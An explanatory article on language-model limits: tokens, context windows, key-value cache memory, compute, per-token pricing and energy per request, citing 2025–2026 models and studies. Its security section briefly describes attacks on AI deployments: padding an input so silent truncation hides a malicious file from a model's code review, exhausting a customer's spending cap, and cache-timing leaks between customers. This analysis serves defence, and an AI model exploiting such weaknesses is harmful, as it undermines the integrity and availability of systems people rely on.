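# Context, Compute and Energy Limits of Language Models and What They Mean for Security

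## What limits does a deployed language model work under?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Companies use these models in chat assistants, coding tools, search pages and customer-service desks. Every deployed model has limits on how much text it can take in and produce, and on the memory, time and electricity available for each request. Some of these limits cause ordinary faults, such as a report that breaks off in the middle or a chatbot that loses what a customer told it an hour earlier. They also matter for security, because an attacker or bad luck can push a system past a limit just when something depends on it.

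### From text to tokens

Limits on how much text a model can handle are measured in tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a word. Software called a tokenizer splits the input into tokens before the model processes it, and turns the model's output back into text. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens is about 600,000 to 800,000 words. The ratio can be quite different for computer code or other languages, so counting tokens is safer than estimating them when working close to a limit.

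### One request, from start to finish

A law firm might use software to send a model a 120,000-word contract and ask which clauses let the supplier raise its prices. At Google's ratio, the contract alone comes to 150,000 to 200,000 tokens. The software adds the question, the firm's general instructions to the model, descriptions of any tools the model may use, and the earlier part of the conversation, all of which also count as input.

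The total has to fit the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request. The window usually covers input and output together. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. The law firm's contract fits easily within these limits. The input and output limits add up to the full window, so the input limit appears to be the window minus room for the longest possible answer.

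The model then works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel and produces the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every token. In the second, it generates new tokens one at a time, rereading the cache for each. The cache has to sit in fast memory, so longer text needs more of it. In January 2025 the Qwen team at Alibaba released two small models with million-token windows. According to the team's requirements, quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, processing a full million tokens takes at least 120 gigabytes of graphics memory for the smaller model and at least 320 for the larger. Compressed copies of the smaller model itself fit in a file of four to eight gigabytes, so most of the memory goes to handling the text.

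In the second phase, decode, the model generates its output one token at a time and adds each new token to the text it uses to work out the next. Willison also reports a measurement by Awni Hannun, who gave a compressed copy of the smaller Qwen model 120,000 tokens of input on an Apple M2 Ultra chip. Prefill took 350 seconds, or about 340 tokens a second, so a user would have waited almost six minutes for the first word. Decode ran at 31 tokens a second, so each output token took about eleven times as long as an input token. Data-centre hardware is far faster at both, but on any hardware the model must finish token 499 of an ordinary answer before it can start on token 500.

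Decode normally ends when the model generates a marker for the end of its answer. It also ends if the output reaches the output cap, the largest number of tokens a model may generate in one response. Most current models work on a problem before they answer it, and the tokens they generate while doing so, called reasoning tokens, count toward the cap even when the user doesn't see them. If a model with a cap of 128,000 tokens uses 100,000 on reasoning, 28,000 remain for the answer, which is perhaps 20,000 words.

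Developers can influence that share through a setting called reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra has five levels, from "low" to "max", and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that the model does not accept "none". Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current top model, also always reasons, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. A request to these models for one word of output can therefore still use many tokens. Vendors have begun to compete on token efficiency. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer output tokens, so that customers get more done within their usage limits.

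Those usage limits are a separate constraint. A provider shares its machines among many customers and caps what each may send per minute. On the lowest of the three standard tiers that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra, a customer may send 5,000 requests and 1,000,000 tokens a minute. A customer who sent all 5,000 requests could use an average of only 200 tokens for each, while a single request with the largest permitted input takes up 92% of the minute's tokens. The law firm could send its contract five or six times a minute before having to wait.

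Power is also a limit. The chips use electricity for every token in both phases, so a data centre with a fixed supply, or a phone with a small battery, can process only so many tokens in an hour. Customers usually notice this limit only indirectly, through prices, queues or rate limits.

### The model keeps nothing between requests

Once the answer is out, the model itself retains none of it. Its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are the same after the request as before. A chat feels continuous because the program around the model supplies the earlier conversation again with every new message. (A provider may keep the processed form of a repeated input to save work, which is prompt caching. This does not give the model a memory, since the old text still takes up its place in the window.)

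This matters a great deal for agents, which are language models run in a loop by a program that lets them use tools and act over many steps. An agent might search a folder, open a file, change a line, run a test and look at the result. The model only generates the request to use a tool. OpenAI tells developers that the application executes the tool and keeps track of pending work. The application then returns the result to the model along with everything that came before.

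An agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and add 5,000 tokens of tool results and model output at every step. If each request resends the full history, the hundredth request carries 505,000 tokens. The hundred requests total 25.75 million input tokens, although the session contains about half a million. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total input. If nobody trims the history, the 184th request exceeds the 922,000 tokens that GPT-6 Astra accepts, and the session cannot continue.

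The program therefore has to leave something out. It can drop the oldest material or replace it with a shorter summary, which is called compaction and may lose instructions as well as chatter. Providers increasingly do this for their customers. OpenAI's *Changelog* says that the company launched compaction on its own servers in February 2026. In September, OpenAI opened a test version of a service for agents in which it also manages the session and recovers it after a failure. Such a session can last for days as a record in OpenAI's software, but the model works only from the part of that record that the software puts into the window.

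### Published limits at the end of 2026

Leading hosted models now typically have a context window of about a million tokens. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of roughly that size for every model it describes in detail among those Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November 2026. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. Google reports a score of 61 for Gemini 4 Neon, released a day after GPT-6.2 Astra.

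The table below covers these four, GPT-6 Astra, and two models that anyone can download and run. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra come from their makers. The figures for the other hosted models are second-hand. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a software directory entry, draws on OpenAI's model page, while AI Toolbox (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* report Google's limits.

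| Model | Context window (tokens) | Output cap (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 1,050,000, at most 922,000 of it input | 128,000 | TrustList |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 1,050,000, at most 922,000 of it input | 128,000 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default | AI Toolbox |
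| Gemini 4 Neon (November 2026) | 1,000,000 | 64,000 in a normal response, up to 1,000,000 in the background | NDTV Profit |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025), open-weight | 10,000,000 claimed | the operator's choice | Willison |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M (2025), small enough for a personal computer | 1,000,000 with 120 GB of graphics memory; about 250,000 for a compressed copy on a Mac | the operator's choice | Willison |

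"Open-weight" means that the maker publishes the weights. The two downloadable models are from 2025 and do not represent the best open-weight models today. They do show that a model's full context window is usable only on hardware with enough memory. The provider of a rented service has already bought that memory, but a laptop can run out of memory before the context reaches a million tokens.

Context windows have hardly grown in more than two years. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already accepted 1,048,576 tokens of input in March 2024, according to Willison's notes, but it could generate only 8,192. Output limits have since grown to eight times that figure for Gemini 4 Carbon's default and almost sixteen times for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, probably largely because the output now has to include reasoning too. Some developers still hope to make the window itself much larger. The newest entrant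 is Subquadratic's Savant model, which Dotson (2026) reported on 2 December in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*.

### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit is one at which the service refuses or truncates a request. *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes such a refusal from a Google robotics model. The documentation gave an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens, but the service rejected everything above 131,072, an eighth of that, and returned an error message with the lower figure. The user found the same lower figure by querying the service for the model's limits. Anthropic offers a similar query. A program that checks the limit when it starts is more reliable than one that uses a number copied from a web page or from the table above.

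Software can also cut an input to fit the context window, which is harder to notice than a refusal. When Willison tried the small Qwen model on his Mac in January 2025, he gave it the source code of one of his projects, about 63,000 tokens, and asked for a detailed description. The answer seemed to cover only the last file. The usage report showed that the model had received 2,048 tokens, the default window in Ollama, the program he was using to run it. Ollama had discarded about 97% of his input without an error. When he raised the setting to 80,000 tokens, he soon ran into a second hard limit as his computer began to run out of memory.

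Under a soft limit, the model receives the whole input, but its answers get worse as the input grows. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote in early 2025 that every model seemed to get confused and stop following its instructions beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. A commenter on the forum Hacker News put the onset at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 and suggested the name "context rot". These are users' impressions of models that are now old. Google reports a score of 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, so a very long input no longer means a poor answer on that test. No error code marks the point where quality starts to fall, so a model's effective context, the input length up to which it still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task, has to be measured.

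### What this has to do with security

Information security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can access it. Integrity means that information and the results a system produces from it stay correct, and that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A resource limit can damage any of the three, with or without an attacker.

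The shortening of Willison's input was an integrity failure. If he had asked for a security review instead of a description, the model would have reviewed about 3% of the code, and the report could easily have passed for a review of all of it. Because the end of the input was apparently kept, an attacker able to append a long, harmless file could have exploited the same default to keep a malicious file from reaching the model.

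In July 2026 OpenAI gave customers the option of a monthly spending cap, beyond which their requests fail with an error. The cap protects customers from large bills, but anyone who can make a customer's application spend money fast enough can take it offline until the month ends or someone raises the cap.

The threat to confidentiality comes from attempts to save computation. Prompt caching lets a provider avoid processing the same long input twice, but the provider must keep data derived from the customer's text after the request ends. In May 2026 OpenAI extended the default storage time to 24 hours, except for customers with a no-data-retention arrangement. According to TrustList, the choice for GPT-6.2 Astra is between 30 minutes and 12 hours. While the data is stored, a repeated input gets a faster reply than a new one. If a service shared its cache between customers, one customer could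 learn from the speed of a reply that another had recently sent the same text.

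## Why do long inputs cost so much compute and memory?

Providers keep processed text because processing it again takes a lot of compute and memory, and the total demand grows faster than the text does. Most of that demand comes from the arithmetic a model performs on its input and the memory its key-value cache occupies while it writes. A few published dimensions of a model are enough to estimate both. The example here is a model with 80 layers and 70 billion parameters, or weights, each a 16-bit number. Its design is plain and older than those of the leading models of 2026, and the calculations need only basic arithmetic.

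### Operations per token

A language model multiplies numbers derived from the text by its weights and adds up the results. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass (one run through the model) takes about two operations per weight for each token. The example model needs 140 billion operations for every token it reads or generates.

Many current models need far fewer operations than their size suggests. In a design known as mixture of experts, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for a given token. That comes to 98 billion operations per token, less than the example model needs, although the DeepSeek model has 23 times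 as many parameters. (All 1.6 trillion still have to be in memory, since the next token may need different ones.)

This computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, grows faster. In every layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. This lets the model use the definition of "the Supplier" on page 2 of a contract when it processes a mention of the term on page 200.

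The thousandth token needs a thousand comparisons and the two-thousandth needs two thousand, so an input of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2. Suppose the example model's queries are 8,192 numbers wide. Comparing one query with one key and mixing in one value then takes about 4 × 8,192 operations per layer, or 2.6 million over 80 layers. For a whole input, the two parts of the bill are:

- work with the weights: 140 billion × *n*
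- attention: 1.3 million × *n*²

They are equal at about 107,000 tokens. Below that length, the weights account for most of the compute, and the total grows roughly in proportion to length. Well above it, doubling the input nearly quadruples the compute. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this quadratic growth as the fundamental constraint on models that improve their answers by reasoning at length, because reasoning tokens lengthen the context just as input does.

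### The cache and the speed of decode

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new token arrives, so the model computes them once and keeps them. Without this store, the key-value cache, it would have to repeat the whole prefill for every token of its answer. The size of the cache follows from a short formula:

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value**

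The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel, and the head dimension is how many numbers make up each of its keys and values. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte for perhaps four characters of text. At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 43 GB.

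A server for such a model might have eight accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, each with 80 GB of fast memory. The weights take up 140 of the 640 GB, which leaves 500 GB for caches. That is enough for 11 requests of 131,072 tokens at once, or 186 requests of 8,192 tokens. Real servers fit fewer because they also need working memory for the calculation. According to Willison, memory use in Hannun's test with 120,000 tokens peaked at 22 GB during prefill and 12 GB during decode.

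Memory also limits the speed of decode. To generate one token, the chips must read every active weight and, with ordinary attention, the entire cache. This reading takes far longer than the arithmetic. Suppose each accelerator can read 3 terabytes and perform a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, which are round figures for a data-centre chip with 80 GB. The eight chips together then need about 6 milliseconds to read the weights and less than a fiftieth of a millisecond for the 140 billion operations. During prefill, one reading of the weights serves thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed instead. This is why Hannun's machine took eleven times as long to generate an output token as to process an input token.

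### Sharing the machine between requests

A provider can make better use of those idle arithmetic units by serving many requests together, since reading the weights once can then produce one token for each request. On the assumptions above, a single short request gets about 170 tokens a second from the eight chips. With 186 short requests, each gets about 38 tokens a second, but the chips produce about 7,000 in total.

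The simplest way to batch requests is to collect a group and run it until all have finished, but this wastes capacity when the outputs differ in length. If four requests need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 output tokens, the batch runs for 1,000 steps and has room for 4,000 tokens, but generates only 1,600. Under continuous batching, the server checks after every step whether a request has finished and gives its place to the next one in the queue. This keeps the batch nearly full as long as requests are waiting.

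Continuous batching does not reduce output quality in principle, because the requests share only the weights. In practice, a chip can add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size, which changes the rounding. DeepSeek wrote its own low-level routines for V4 so that results are bit-for-bit identical regardless of the batch.

What continuous batching cannot do is create memory. Every request that joins brings its own cache, so the length of the inputs decides how many can share the machine:

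| Input tokens | Prefill operations (quadrillions) | Share due to attention | Cache per request | Requests that fit | Output tokens per second, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.2 | 7% | 2.7 GB | 186 | about 7,000 |
| 131,072 | 41 | 55% | 43 GB | 11 | about 430 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,451 | 90% | 328 GB | 1 | about 50 |

On eight chips, prefill for the example model would take at best 0.15 seconds for the shortest input, 5 seconds for the middle one and 3 minutes for the longest. One request of 131,072 tokens also takes the place of sixteen short ones, which an attacker can exploit. A long prefill can also delay other customers' answers, and one remedy is to run prefill and decoding on separate machines. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later and cheaper DeepSeek model, describes a system that does this and lets the operator add capacity for either phase independently.

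### Making the cache smaller

On these figures, nobody could sell million-token requests cheaply with the example model. Developers have therefore attacked every term in the cache formula.

The example already saves memory by using grouped heads. A query width of 8,192 means 64 query heads of dimension 128. In the original form of attention, each would have its own keys and values, but here eight query heads share one set. Without this grouping, the cache would be eight times as large, and a single request of 131,072 tokens would need 344 GB. Sharing reduces the variety of what the model stores, but *DeepSeek-V4* calls eight key-value heads of dimension 128 a common configuration, so many developers evidently accept the loss. A further step is to store one compact list of numbers, called a latent, that serves all the heads. V4 uses the same list as both key and value, which removes the factor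 of 2 from the formula.

Models can also save memory by storing fewer cache entries than there are tokens. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 merge the entries of a few neighbouring tokens into one, and others merge many more. Merging loses detail, so every layer also keeps uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens, which usually matter most for predicting the next word. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the combined measures shrink the cache at a million tokens to about 2% of what the common configuration needs.

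Sparse attention reduces how much stored data the model reads and how much arithmetic it does. The model first scores all stored entries with a lightweight comparison, which DeepSeek calls an indexer, and then performs full attention only on the entries with the highest scores. A relevant passage may score too low, and that layer then leaves it out. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model, which combines sparse attention with compression, needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor V3.2, which already used sparse attention.

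*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* takes all of this further, to 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that covers the whole context. The published settings account for that number exactly. Of the model's 40 layers, two attend only to recent tokens and 34 reuse the long-range entries of an earlier layer, so four layers produce entries of their own. Three of these four merge each pair of tokens, which makes 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 new entries per token. An entry has 512 numbers at four bits each, or 256 bytes, and 32 bytes of scale factors. The indexer's key adds 68 bytes. The total is 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes, against 327,680 for the example model. A million tokens take 0.89 GB instead of 328 GB, and the 500 GB that had room for one such request would hold about 560 caches of this size. (DeepSeek's model has many more weights, so on the same eight chips there would be less room to begin with.)

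The model also does less arithmetic. In each layer that attends to the whole context, a new token draws on 512 selected entries and a window of 128 recent tokens, however long the input is. An indexer still scans the whole context, so computation per token grows with length, but slowly. DeepSeek reports that increasing the context 256-fold, from about 4,000 tokens to a million, raises the operations per output token by only a quarter. During prefill, most of the input passes through only the first 20 layers, because the model derives the long-range entries of the other 20 from the output of layer 20. It therefore uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token, out of 552 billion in its main network.

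DeepSeek calls the loss of quality from four-bit cache entries marginal, though it kept eight bits for the entries of recent tokens because they proved sensitive to rounding. It also judges that earlier designs went too far by selecting entries only once for the entire network, and V4.1-Flash repeats the selection at some layers. These are the developer's own assessments. DeepSeek also reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash while using a quarter of the cache, but the newer model has almost twice as many parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Gains from these and other changes could hide some loss from the compression.

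Linear attention updates a running summary of fixed size instead of storing an entry for each token. Memory use therefore stays constant, and total work grows in proportion to the length of the text. But a fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of an ever longer text, so the model may fail to recall an exact name or number from much earlier. For this reason, developers often combine linear layers with a few ordinary attention layers.

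### Reusing a prefill

Much of a deployed model's input is text it has already processed, such as a customer-service bot's instructions or an agent's history. Prompt caching stores the key-value cache of that text for reuse. This works because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The entries for the first 100,000 tokens of a request depend only on those tokens, so they are valid for any other request that begins with the same 100,000. A change near the beginning invalidates the entries for everything after it. A program that puts the current time at the top of its instructions will therefore hardly ever benefit from caching, but moving the time to the end would preserve almost all of the benefit.

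The saving applies only to prefill. A loaded cache takes up as much fast memory as a fresh one, and the model must still read it during decode. The cache also has to be stored between uses. By the formula, the example model's cache for 900,000 tokens takes up 295 GB, while V4.1-Flash's takes up 0.8 GB. Small caches have made it practical to store them for longer. DeepSeek, for example, keeps the long-range entries on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours.

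Prompt caching normally leaves the answer unchanged apart from rounding, but V4.1-Flash is an exception. DeepSeek discards the cache entries for recent tokens after a few minutes because they take up a lot of space and are rarely useful after that. If a customer returns later, the system rebuilds them approximately by reprocessing only the last 128 tokens of the stored text. Rebuilding them exactly would mean reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer involved, which DeepSeek found required too much compute in production. The same text can therefore produce slightly different internal states depending on where the stored part ends. DeepSeek says this barely affected response quality in its experiments.

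### What customers pay

Customers pay for this compute and memory by the token. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The higher output price reflects how slow decode is. On one of the model's two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, each output token counts as ten tokens against a customer's rate limit, according to Amazon's page for the model.

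Above 272,000 input tokens, Astra's prices rise to $20 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The higher rates apply to the full request, not just the tokens beyond the threshold. A request with 272,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output costs $3.72, and one more input token raises that to $6.94. OpenAI applies the same multipliers to its smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

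A request with 900,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs 0.9 × $20 + 0.02 × $75 = $19.50. If all the input comes from the cache, the input rate is $2 per million tokens and the total falls to $3.30. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to write text to the cache, so the first request costs $24. Two requests cost $27.30 with caching and $39 without, and each further request about the same text saves $16.20.

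Anthropic used to charge the same way. When it offered a million-token window for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, it doubled the input price for requests above 200,000 tokens. Willison noted the end of that premium on 13 March 2026, when the full window became generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, later models have no premium either, so a request of 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one of 9,000. Google has doubled the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens but charges a single rate for its Flash models. The table compares prices from August to October 2026.

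| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Price for long inputs | 900,000 in, 20,000 out | The same with all input cached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $20 / $75 above 272,000 | $19.50 | $3.30 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | the same | $10.00 | $1.23 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | the same | $4.00 | $0.58 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $2 / $12 | $4 / $18 above 200,000 | $3.96 | $0.72, plus storage | Google |

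The comparison is rough because each company's tokenizer splits the same document into a different number of tokens. Google charges $4.50 an hour per million tokens for cache storage with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or $4.05 an hour for this input. Each cached request saves $3.24, so the cache saves money overall only if at least two requests use it every hour.

Long inputs have not become cheap for every provider to serve. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model of October 2026, costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens for prompts under 100,000 tokens and five times as much for longer ones. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, about 90% of requests to the previous Haiku were below that threshold. Anthropic can therefore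 offer most customers a very low price while charging more for the requests that use the most memory. Google may be moving the other way, since Puter's developer guide *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists a single rate for Gemini 4 Argon at any length. A flat price can mean that a compressed cache has flattened the cost or that short requests subsidise long ones, and outsiders can't tell which from a price list.

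The difference is largest for agents, because they resend their history at every step. At Astra's prices without caching, the 25.75 million input tokens of the hundred-step session described earlier cost $440.80. The session crosses the threshold at the 54th request, and the last 47 requests account for $366.60 of the total. If the program caches every new piece of history and the cache never expires between steps, the input costs $52.59. On Claude Fable 5.1, which has no threshold and a price of $0.25 per million cached tokens, the same number of tokens would cost $12.62.

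## How much energy does a request use, and when does power set the limit?

Part of what customers pay for each token is the cost of electricity. A server draws power for as long as it works on a request, and requests that share the server also share the energy. The usual estimate is therefore:

**energy per request = server power × time ÷ requests served together × overhead**

The overhead is mostly cooling. Operators measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a data centre takes in divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, a data centre takes in 1.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour its computers use.

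A request uses much less energy when it shares a server with others. Suppose the eight-chip example server draws 7 kilowatts at a site with a PUE of 1.2. With 186 short requests at once, it generates about 7,000 tokens a second, so each token takes 1 joule and an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 joules, or 0.1 Wh with cooling. A request alone on the server gets about 170 tokens a second, and the same answer takes 4.1 Wh, or slightly less because a lightly loaded server draws somewhat less power. Neither figure includes prefill. Reading an input of 8,192 tokens occupies all eight chips for at least 0.15 seconds and adds 0.35 Wh, more than three times the energy of the shared answer.

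### Estimates for a short question

A widely repeated figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT question comes from a 2023 estimate by researcher Alex de Vries. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) estimates 0.3 Wh. The calculation assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters and a 500-token answer, which takes 10¹⁴ operations to generate. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second but may reach only a tenth of that when it serves a chatbot, so the answer takes one chip about a second. Including its share of the power for the server and building, the chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and about 70% of that on average, so the answer uses about 1,050 joules, or 0.3 Wh.

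De Vries assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, on older chips running at full power. Epoch AI had to guess the size of OpenAI's model, which OpenAI had not published, and its estimate could range from 0.1 to 4 Wh under other assumptions.

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates energy per query from the measured number of tokens a fully loaded H100 server generates per second. The researchers all work at Microsoft, but they used public benchmark results for open-weight models. The measured speed covers all the requests on the server, so energy per query is power × PUE × output tokens ÷ tokens per second. Since most of these quantities vary, the researchers drew 10,000 random combinations, with power centred on 70% of the server's maximum, PUE mostly between 1.05 and 1.40, and a median answer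 of 300 tokens. The input was always 500 tokens.

For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median simulated query used 0.31 Wh, and the middle half used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. With a median answer of 5,000 tokens, which is more typical of reasoning models, the median rose to 3.91 Wh and the middle half used between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues have since published the study in the journal *Joule*, with the same median for short queries. The medians in an earlier draft were 0.34 and 4.32 Wh, so the second digit is uncertain.

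OpenAI and Google have published similar figures for the energy a request uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). He didn't explain in that passage how OpenAI calculated this or how long an average query is. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory around them 0.06, idle spare machines 0.02 and the building's overhead 0.02. Under a narrower accounting method from earlier work, Google gets only 0.10 Wh, so the choice of what to count changes the result by a factor of 2.4.

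Four figures for energy per request fall between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, but this is weaker agreement than the narrow range suggests because they describe different things. Google's is a median and OpenAI's is an average, which a few very long answers can raise. The estimates by Epoch AI and Microsoft both assume H100 chips running at about 70% of full power, so an error in that assumption would affect both. All four figures date from 2025 and cover short chat messages.

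### Measured differences between tasks

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations on H100 chips and their successor, the B200. On the B200, a response to a hard science question with reasoning switched on took 4,625 joules (1.28 Wh) on average, about 25 times the 184 joules (0.05 Wh) for a response in ordinary conversation.

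Reasoning requests use more energy than conversations mostly because their responses are longer, with about ten times as many tokens. They also use more energy per token because their larger caches leave room for fewer requests at once. On a single chip, for example, Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 conversations at once but only 128 reasoning requests, and its energy per token rose from 0.15 to 0.31 joules.

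These figures are lower than Microsoft's partly because Chung and colleagues counted only the graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of AI accelerator, included smaller models, and compared each model at its most efficient setting. Hardware affected energy use less than the task did. At the same limit on delay, a B200 typically used about a third less energy than an H100. Storing weights in eight bits, which saves energy on a busy server, raised consumption by 13% to 56% when only 8 to 16 requests shared the machine. A company that runs its own lightly used server can't assume it will match a large provider's efficiency.

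### Long inputs and agents

None of these figures covers a request like the law firm's contract. Oviedo and colleagues warn that an input of 100,000 tokens would take substantially more energy than their method shows. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) report in *The Real Cost of Context* that inputs in earlier studies rarely exceeded 4,000 tokens. One study used prompts of eight tokens.

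Krupp and colleagues ran a Mistral model with 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on their own machines. They varied the input from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and the output from 500 to 2,000, and began each prompt with a random number so that the server could not reuse an earlier prefill. For a single request on two H200 chips with 2,000 tokens of output, the formula they fitted to their measurements gives 1.4 Wh at 10,000 input tokens and 9.3 Wh at 200,000. About half of the 9.3 Wh goes into reading the input. Each output token also takes more energy with the longer input, 8.2 joules instead of 2.4, because the model has a larger cache to reread.

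These measurements cover only the GPUs. Energy per request would be lower if requests shared the machine and higher with a larger model. Epoch AI estimated almost 40 Wh for an input of 100,000 tokens to a model with 100 billion active parameters, whereas the formula gives 4.3 Wh for the Mistral model. Krupp and colleagues also estimated the energy use of Mistral's hosted service from the local setup with the most similar response times, which served one request at a time. This estimate is much weaker evidence than the measurements, because a provider with more chips could respond just as quickly while serving many customers.

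Agents combine long inputs with many steps. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent work through 50 software tasks one after another on a server with two GPUs. A task used 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, as much as 2,700 of Microsoft's short queries. At the server's average draw of 1,406 watts, that is about 35 minutes of work.

The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server did when it processed many chat requests together. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of sharing, the agent's growing context and the time spent waiting for tools. Their tests with mathematics problems suggest that the lack of sharing matters most. Solving those problems one at a time, without tools, took about 30 joules per output token, which is 32 times the figure for shared chat requests and about half the agent's figure. The agent's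 task might therefore take a few tens of watt-hours on a busy commercial server, though the saving would be smaller if its long context left little memory for other requests.

The server's GPUs accounted for only 55% to 59% of its energy use. The rest went to the main processors, fans, power supplies and other parts, so GPU-only results, such as those from Chung's and Krupp's teams, can leave out much of a server's energy use.

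The energy that agents use in practice is harder to estimate. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* describes a user whose coding agent used 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks of 2026, the great majority of them from rereading its own context. Its electricity breakdown assumes that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a fresh one, which is a guess about the provider's machines. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a literature review from November 2026, calls the energy consumption of agents largely unexplored. It suggests measuring energy per successful task, which would include the energy used by failed attempts.

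### What one megawatt can serve

A megawatt supplies a million watt-hours every hour. At the Microsoft study's median energy use for each query length, that is enough for 3.2 million short queries or 256,000 long ones.

Both numbers are too high for planning. Total consumption depends on the average energy per query, which a minority of long answers pulls above the median. A site also has to power its network, spare servers and machines that sit idle when demand is low. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for these. They estimate that a billion short queries use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each, so a megawatt serves about 1.4 million an hour. If one query in ten is long, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours and a megawatt serves about 590,000 an hour.

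| Request | Energy (Wh) | What the figure includes | Requests per megawatt-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short query, median | 0.31 | server and cooling | 3,200,000 | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Short query, average | 0.73 | also network, spare and idle machines | 1,400,000 | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Mix with 10% long queries, average | 1.7 | also network, spare and idle machines | 590,000 | Oviedo and colleagues |
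| Long query, median | 3.91 | server and cooling | 256,000 | Oviedo and colleagues |
| 200,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | 9.3 | GPUs only, one request at a time | 107,000 | Krupp and colleagues |
| Coding task by an agent | 830 | whole server, one request at a time | 1,200 | Luo and colleagues |

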